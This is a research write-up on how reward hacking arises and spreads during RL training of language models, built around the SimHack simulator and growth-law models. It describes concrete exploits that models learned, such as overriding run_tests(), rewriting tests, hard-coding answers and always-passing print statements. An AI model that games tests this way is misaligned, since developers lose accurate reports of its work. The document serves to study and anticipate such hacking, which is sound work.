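For 992 prompts, two complete tables of effects between all pairs would require fitting 7.9 million values, whereas the vectors require 7,936 per dimension. To fit the vectors, Deng and colleagues feed the simulator the batches from real reference runs. After each update, they compare its predicted probabilities with the observed shares of the three behaviors, and they choose the values that make the observations most likely. They then freeze these values and simulate new recipes (combinations of model, prompt order and training settings). Because the vectors are specific to individual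 prompts, SimHack can't simulate prompts missing from the reference runs.

### The runs and what changed onset

The data come from 325 runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B under 33 recipes, with about 19.3 million rollouts. In 305 runs, the model could write its own run_tests(). The other 20 used a second loophole, in which the prompt showed example tests and the flawed checker ran only those. In those runs, a response counted as a hack if it passed every example but none of the remaining tests. Most of the conclusions therefore rest on the run_tests() loophole.

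A model that hacked more before training did not always reach onset earlier. The coupled equations allow this because onset also depends on which prompts the early hacks occur on and how much those prompts affect the others.

More rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. GRPO also gives a lone success a larger advantage in a larger group, which would make onset earlier too. The runs can't separate the two explanations, because going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt with 16 prompts per step also quadrupled the batch. For that change, the two-arm model predicts half as many steps to onset but twice as many total rollouts.

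Learning rate and prompt order also changed onset. Starting with easy problems led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. GRPO's normalization supports this explanation, because it gives a lone hack a much larger advantage when the rest of its group fails.

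SimHack can also rank prompts by how much a hack on one prompt increases hacking on others. The three highest-ranked prompts in the example-tests runs all produced crude shortcuts. In one, the code returned stored answers for three specific inputs and zero for everything else. At first, clear hard-coding like this was much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate training.

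### Checking the predictions

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe and predicted onset for the larger model under eight. They simulated each recipe 100 times and compared the median onset with that of real runs. As a baseline, they split the ten real runs of each recipe in half and used one half to predict the other.

| Recipe for the 4B model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
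|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 (the reference recipe) | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Average without the lower learning rate | 12.9% | 26.9% |

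The zero errors almost certainly come from a scoring rule that counts a run's last step as its onset if the run never reaches a 50% hack rate. The error was zero for both the median and the 20th percentile of onset, in the real runs and the simulated ones. Ten independent runs are very unlikely to reach 50% on the same step, so probably none of them reached it. This fits the lower learning rate, 0.00003 instead of 0.00007, which should multiply the delay by 2.3. SimHack correctly predicted that the exploit would not take over before the runs ended, but this result doesn't show how well it predicts the step of onset.

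Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, and it still beat the five real runs on six of the remaining seven recipes. Across all eight recipes, the rank correlation between predicted and observed median onsets was 0.85. If both rankings put the low learning rate last, the correlation among the other seven is about 0.78. For the 20th percentile, which matters more to a developer who wants to stop before onset, the two methods were nearly tied, with average losses of 9.0% and 9.5%.

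SimHack can require a lot of compute. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Deng and colleagues also sampled each problem 1,024 times to measure the starting probabilities, which took about a million rollouts, 20 times as many as a 193-step run generates at the default settings. They include this step in their compute comparison but don't give a figure for it. Sampling takes less compute than training, and developers can reuse the measurements for any recipe with the same initial model, so the method makes most sense when there are many recipes to compare.

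Deng and colleagues then designed new prompt orders to delay hacking and trained with the four that looked most promising in simulation. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The gain over a random order may be smaller, because the ordinary orders included easy-first, which tends to lead to early hacking. Some of the gain may also come from the designs themselves, so measuring how much selecting orders by simulation added would require testing the rejected designs too.

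Over all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation would average 0.76 if the simulator placed the four chosen orders after the four ordinary ones, as in the real runs, but ranked the orders within each group at random.

### How much identical runs differ

The baseline errors show how much onset varies between runs of the same recipe. A typical gap of 27% between two five-run medians implies a standard deviation of around 40% of the mean, if onset times are roughly normal. Runs of the same recipe used the same prompt order, so most of this variation presumably comes from which rollouts the model sampled. In the earlier calculation with random hits, a spread of this size would mean that each hit raises the exploit's odds by about 40%. The true figure could be lower, because hits on some prompts matter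 more than hits on others, and this difference also adds to the spread.

Seeds can also change whether an exploit takes over at all. Bottman and Oblomkov describe each run by the expected reward for an honest attempt divided by the guaranteed reward for the false claim. When they set this ratio to 0.93, two runs looked alike for 30 steps, but only one ended up honest. Their model of the competition between honesty and the exploit had given each run a 15% to 59% chance of staying honest. For a harder task at a ratio of 0.92, they recorded a predicted chance of 4% to 13% before training, and none of the three runs stayed honest by their criterion.

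The starting model also affects the final hack fraction. In ten runs by Li and colleagues where all problems shared the same wrong answer, this fraction ranged from 2% to 56%. The runs used exact average gradients, so none of this variation came from sampling.

### Selection, drift and inflow in the fitted simulator

| Part of SimHack | Closest counterpart in the simple theory |
|---|---|
| Advantages multiplied by sender vectors | Selection |
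| Multinomial draws | Sampling noise, the counterpart of drift |
| Additive term b | Selection on all prompts, passed on through coupling |
| Multiplicative term A, when negative | The pull of a KL penalty |
| Multiplicative term A, when positive | None; the log-odds rise faster the further they have already risen |
| Small minimum for zero starting probabilities | Standing variation |

The simulator has no true inflow, because the additive term in its program changes each behavior's log-odds. A value of 0.1 multiplies a behavior's odds by 1.1, so a hack at 0.01% rises only to 0.011%. Deng and colleagues first present the term as an amount added directly to each behavior's probability, which would be inflow.

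The selection part is close to the GRPO theory. When only hacks pass, averaging their advantages over all of a prompt's rollouts gives the push derived earlier for a single prompt. SimHack then learns how much of this push transfers to each of the other prompts.

SimHack's accuracy supports the idea that onset can be predicted largely from starting probabilities, GRPO advantages and coupling between prompts. Values fitted to the smaller model also worked for the larger one, so how prompts influence each other may depend more on the problems than on the model. But the fit doesn't show which growth law is right, because the multiplicative term can speed up or slow down changes in the log-odds in ways that no simple law predicts, and it could make up for errors elsewhere in SimHack. Refitting SimHack without that term would test the growth law, and refitting it so that each prompt affects only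 itself would show how much of its accuracy comes from coupling.

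## Where the models fail to describe language models

SimHack sorts every response into one of three categories of behavior, which stay fixed for the whole run. The two-arm model is stricter because it assumes that the exploit never changes, depends on a single choice and starts at a known frequency. Extra terms can account for shared parameters, Adam, clipping and improving legitimate skill, but those three assumptions are harder to fix.

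### Fixed behaviors

In a bandit, training changes how often the policy picks each arm but not what the arm does. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer as either Alice or Bob, and the result comes close to a bandit. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled "Distribution: A" but refuses them when they are labeled "Distribution: B", and Bob does the reverse.

When reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on those questions and fell from 0.40 to 0 on questions with label B. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model still had the ability to answer those with label B, but it had stopped answering as Bob.

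If Alice is right about 60% of the time and her share of responses doubles from 50% to 100%, accuracy should double from 0.30 to 0.60. It rose by less in the main runs because they were evaluated at temperature 0, where the model always picks the more likely name, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs evaluated at temperature 1, accuracy rose from about 0.30 to 0.60. The same approach worked with 20 policies, each answering under three of six labels. Training on three labels selected the one policy that answered under all three.

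A version with dated questions tests the growth laws more closely because two of its policies earn the same reward. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of the transcripts came from a policy that answers questions dated up to 2024, 15% from one that answers up to 2025, and 5% from one that answers up to 2026. The last two policies both answer questions dated 2025. After training on those questions, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, which leaves at most 19% for the 2026 policy. If the model started with the proportions in its data, the ratio between the two grew from 3 to at least 4.3. The ratio would stay at 3 under replicator dynamics and grow under the plain gradient.

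Barzdukas and colleagues call their results existence proofs because the experiments show that training can reweight behaviors much as a bandit does, but not that it usually does. They built the arms into the model, and the first few words of a response determine which arm it uses. They found it hard to make the setup more natural in several ways at once. An exploit that arises in ordinary training has no opening words that identify it, and the updates that make it more common can also change how the model carries it out.

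The bandit is a better approximation if the exploit settles into one form early. After training in *Countdown-Code*, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model overrode the test function in more than 99.9% of its hacks. But uniform hacks at the end of a run don't show that the exploit had the same form throughout.

### Exploits that fail, fade and return

The growth laws also don't allow an exploit's share to reverse direction. Each has the form dp/dt = f(p), so the current share alone determines whether the exploit spreads or declines. If the share falls from 30% to 20%, f must be negative at 25%, and the share can never rise back through 25%.

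In Wu and Tang's LeetCode runs, test rewriting faded after about 10 steps and returned after about 25 as print statements that always pass. This pattern held across five random seeds for both models. One early rewrite would have rejected even a correct solution, because it required the code to report that "abc" and "abdc" are not one edit apart. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and the Llama model on 78.9%.

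A second variable can produce this pattern, if the exploit's success rate e improves during training. With s again as the honest success rate, the average reward is pe + (1−p)s, and following its gradient gives

dp/dt = η(e − s) · [p(1−p)]²

de/dt = κηp · [e(1−e)]²

where κ is how easily the model improves at the exploit, relative to how easily it changes its tendency to attempt it. While e is below s, attempts become rarer, but the model still gets better at the exploit from the few that succeed. Once e passes s, attempts become more common again.

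Suppose half of the rollouts attempt the exploit at first, 2% of those attempts succeed, and honest solutions succeed 10% of the time throughout. With κ = 1, attempts fall to 15% of rollouts, then recover, passing 50% again when about 61% of them succeed. With κ = 0.5, attempts fall to 1.6% before recovering, and with κ = 0.25, they fall to about 0.01%. At 0.01%, a developer would probably conclude that the model had permanently stopped attempting the exploit.

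Wu and Tang's models changed their method abruptly, so "skill" may be the wrong word for e. It could instead be the share of attempts that use print statements, with neither form of the exploit changing. This would be a three-armed bandit, in which the combined share of the two exploit arms can fall and then rise. The rebound therefore rules out any one-dimensional growth law but not bandits in general.

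Counting successful hacks during the retreat would help tell the two explanations apart. With fixed arms and replicator dynamics, the working form always earns more reward than average, so its share of rollouts can't fall. In the skill model with κ = 0.5, however, successful hacks drop from 1% of rollouts to less than 0.2% before they recover. Wu and Tang suggest a third possibility, that the models learned what kind of output passes from honest attempts during the retreat. In the equations, that would be an inflow to e from ordinary training.

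Golechha and colleagues report that in a number of long runs, the language model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to near zero, and it then learned to hack again, more robustly than before. They have no explanation and don't know whether this is only a training pathology. Adding a skill variable to the population-dynamics and bandit models doesn't explain the collapse, because small, accurate gradient steps never lower the average reward.

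### Exploits that need several actions

Suppose that an exploit requires K separate actions and earns Δ only if the model takes all of them in the same rollout. Each action has its own log-odds and starts with probability a. Under the plain gradient,

da/dt = ηΔ · a^(K+1) · (1−a)²

When a reward requires several actions together, each action gains nothing from rollouts in which another is missing, so its growth depends on the probability that the others are present. *LongRLVR* (2026) proves a similar bound for models that have to select several passages from a long document. The gradient for selecting one needed passage is at most proportional to the probability that the model has selected enough of the others for that passage to matter.

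The next table gives the time, in units of 1/(ηΔ) steps, until half of the rollouts complete the exploit. Each action starts at 10%. With partial credit, each action earns Δ/K by itself.

| Actions needed | Initial chance of taking all of them | Delay, all or nothing | Delay, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 1% | 78 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 475 | 59 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3,370 | 87 |

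When the scorer rewards only the complete exploit, most of the delay comes from the low joint probability of its actions. A one-action exploit that also started at 0.01% would take longer than the four-action one, about 10,000/(ηΔ) steps, because each success of the four-action exploit strengthens four log-odds at once. The two-arm model therefore gives a usable rough estimate if p0 is the joint probability. It fails badly when the scorer gives partial credit, because that cuts the delay for four actions by a factor of almost 40.

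An incomplete exploit can also reduce reward, for example if a half-finished edit to the test file breaks the code. If two actions each start at a probability of 10%, the average update makes both rarer when the penalty for taking only one is more than an eighth of the reward for taking both. Population geneticists call this a fitness valley, where two mutations are each harmful alone but helpful together.

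*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) explains how large populations can cross such valleys without the intermediate type ever becoming common. One of a single mutant's descendants can acquire the second mutation before they all die out. If the first mutation is neutral, it leads to a successful double mutant with a probability of roughly √(μs), where μ is the rate of the second mutation and s is the advantage of the double mutant. If the first mutation carries a disadvantage δ well above √(μs), the probability is roughly μs/δ. When μ is one in a million and s is 0.1, the probability is about 1 in 3,000 for a neutral first mutation and 1 in 100,000 for one with a 1% disadvantage.

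In a population, descendants of an individual with the first mutation can acquire the second. A rollout has no descendants, so a policy can cross a fitness valley only by sampling both actions together. This is feasible because each action may already be fairly common before training, whereas two specific mutations almost never arise in the same individual at once.

Long exploits are a harder case. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, recorded several exploit attempts that took 30 to 40 steps or more. A 35-step attempt succeeds 2.5% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.04% of the time if each step succeeds 80% of the time. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but no exploit earned reward.

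Easier tasks can act as partial credit even if the scorer gives none. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) analyzes a simplified transformer that has to apply a series of operations in the right order. When only the final answer earns reward, the initial gradient becomes exponentially small beyond a certain length. Mixing in shorter problems solves this if difficulty rises only slightly from each length to the next. If the gaps are large, learning stalls for a long time and then jumps. By analogy, a model might learn a long exploit in stages if a short version works on some training problems and a slightly longer one works on others. The long exploit would then take over much earlier than its starting frequency suggests.

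### What sets the starting frequency

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can determine whether an exploit is available at all. In *Countdown-Code*, models solved arithmetic puzzles and could edit the test file. Only two of eight learned to hack when reinforcement learning came first. The other six then trained on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B still had hack rates near zero when reinforcement learning began, but the rates later peaked at 80% to 90%. Removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data kept Qwen2.5-7B's rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, even after training on the cheating examples.

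A second experiment kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share containing cheating (5%, 10% or 20%). In all three small models tested, hacking took off most slowly at 5%, as every growth law predicts if more cheating examples mean a higher p0. The final hacking rates fit the predictions less well. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off near 19% with 5% cheating examples and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger shares, while the two-arm model without a penalty predicts nearly 100% in every case. Competition with legitimate skill could explain the difference.

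*Countdown-Code* also reports hack rates on HumanEval, a separate set of coding problems. The share of Qwen3-8B's passing solutions that were hacks rose from 0.03 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. The increase is evidence that hacking spread to other tasks, but neither number is the starting frequency, p0, of the training run.

### Measuring a frequency near zero

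Golechha and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, their original models never hacked without a description of the exploits, while models trained on synthetic documents about the exploits did so at a very low rate. A model that never hacks in a finite sample can still have a small positive probability of hacking. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when a behavior's probability is far below 1/n, the behavior almost never appears in a sample of n responses, whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

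Such a sample does give an upper bound. Setting the chance of a clean sample, (1−p0)^n, to 5% gives the 95% bound

p0 ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 4,000 responses, the bound is 0.075%, but it applies only to one exploit that the developer chose in advance. *CITE* (2026) derives a bound that covers every unseen category at once and holds at every sample size. With the same 5% chance of error, this bound is about 0.23% for 4,000 responses, three times as high.

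An upper bound on p0 gives only a lower bound on the time to takeover. If p0 is at most 0.075%, smooth growth takes at least about 1,350/(ηΔ) steps under the plain gradient and 7.2/(ηΔ) under the replicator law. The actual delay could be much longer, especially under the plain gradient, so a clean sample is least informative about the delay in that case.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model against language-model judges that accept some empty answers, such as a lone "{". Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses (about 0.011%) matched any of 14 known exploit patterns. At that rate, a sample of 4,000 responses would contain none about 65% of the time. To get takeovers within 300 steps, the researchers made the patterns more frequent at the start of training by adding them to the fine-tuning data.

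They then measured each pattern's frequency in 4,000 responses and multiplied it by the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. The product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. In all 12 main runs with a takeover, the pattern with the highest exposure took off first, whereas the pattern that the judge accepted most often took off first in only six. The onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, with an exponent of −1.03.

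This is the best evidence so far for a central prediction about GRPO, that halving the frequency of a rare exploit doubles its delay. That is a power of −1, whereas the square-root law would give −0.5. The result may not extend to much rarer exploits, because the winning patterns all started with at least 1.92 rewarded responses in a batch of 256, or 0.75%. Patterns with lower exposure never took off in these runs, possibly because the runs were short. The winners had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset, and a pattern that earns one reward per step would need at least 234 steps of a 300-step run to collect that many.

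More efficient sampling could extend such measurements to rarer exploits. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses and repeatedly move the sampling budget toward the unfinished ones that seem most likely to reach a chosen rare event. This gives more reliable estimates than sampling complete responses, but researchers must define the event first, so they can't use it to measure an exploit nobody has thought of.

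### Stale rollouts

The growth laws assume that the current policy produced every rollout. Many training systems generate rollouts and update the model at the same time, so the rollouts come from a policy that is S updates old. In the equations, the rollouts that drive the update then depend on p(t−S) instead of p(t). While the exploit is rare, its share hardly changes over a few steps, so a small lag should barely affect the delay. The lag matters more during the rise, which may take only a few dozen steps. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that larger lags slow early learning in general.

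Large lags can also make training collapse, which the growth laws can't reproduce. In *GAC* (2026), training without a lag was stable, but reward and accuracy collapsed around step 220 with a lag of 8, step 150 with 16 and step 130 with 32. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that Llama models become unstable when the lag multiplied by the learning rate exceeds a roughly constant value. Among its unstable runs, though, the size of the lag had little effect on when they collapsed.

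A delayed correction can produce a boundary of this kind. For example, a quantity that follows dx/dt = −kη · x(t−S), where S is the delay, settles only if kηS is less than π/2. Without a penalty, the two-arm model has no correcting force, so it can't overshoot. A sudden drop in an exploit's share may therefore come from stale rollouts, even if the exploit still earns as much reward as before.

### Changing graders

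Developers also change the scoring during a run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on software tasks in which a model-based judge examined each submission that passed the tests and gave zero reward to any hack it detected. Other judges searched groups of rollouts for suspicious successes and faulty tests.

If a judge catches a fraction d of successful exploits, the exploit's success rate drops from e to (1−d)e. A judge that catches 80% of successful exploits would still let a perfectly reliable exploit spread on problems that honest attempts solve less than 20% of the time. The judge also gives an advantage to forms of the exploit that it catches less often, and a model with a single exploit arm leaves out this effect.

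In four runs, Lyu and colleagues simulated a patched grader by rejecting one pattern outright. Another pattern took off each time, and exposure had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs. They also did four runs without a patch, each with two planted patterns. In three of these, the pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the one that took off first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can gain. A three-armed bandit predicts this succession, but the timing depends on how much of the second pattern survives the first takeover. In the fourth unpatched run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the outputs.

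### Observations that would reject the models

With enough arms and variables, a bandit can fit almost any curve after the fact. Some results would still count against the whole approach:

- Researchers raise an exploit's starting frequency tenfold, keep everything else the same, and see no change in average onset over many runs. Even the replicator law predicts that onset comes 2.3/(ηΔ) steps earlier, or 23 steps for the baseline exploit that gains 0.1 in log-odds per step.
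- The exploit's log-odds rise much more than 25 times as fast when it makes up 50% of rollouts as when it makes up 1%, although neither the grader nor the honest success rate has changed. The plain gradient predicts a ratio of 25, the square-root law 5 and the replicator law 1.
- An exploit fades and returns in on-policy training while its success rate, its mix of forms and the honest success rate all stay constant.
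- An exploit becomes common before any rollout has earned reward from it or from related behavior.
- Average reward falls for many steps under a fixed grader, with fresh rollouts, large batches and a small learning rate. The collapse that Golechha and colleagues saw would qualify if it happened again under these conditions, but their training used rollouts that were one step old.
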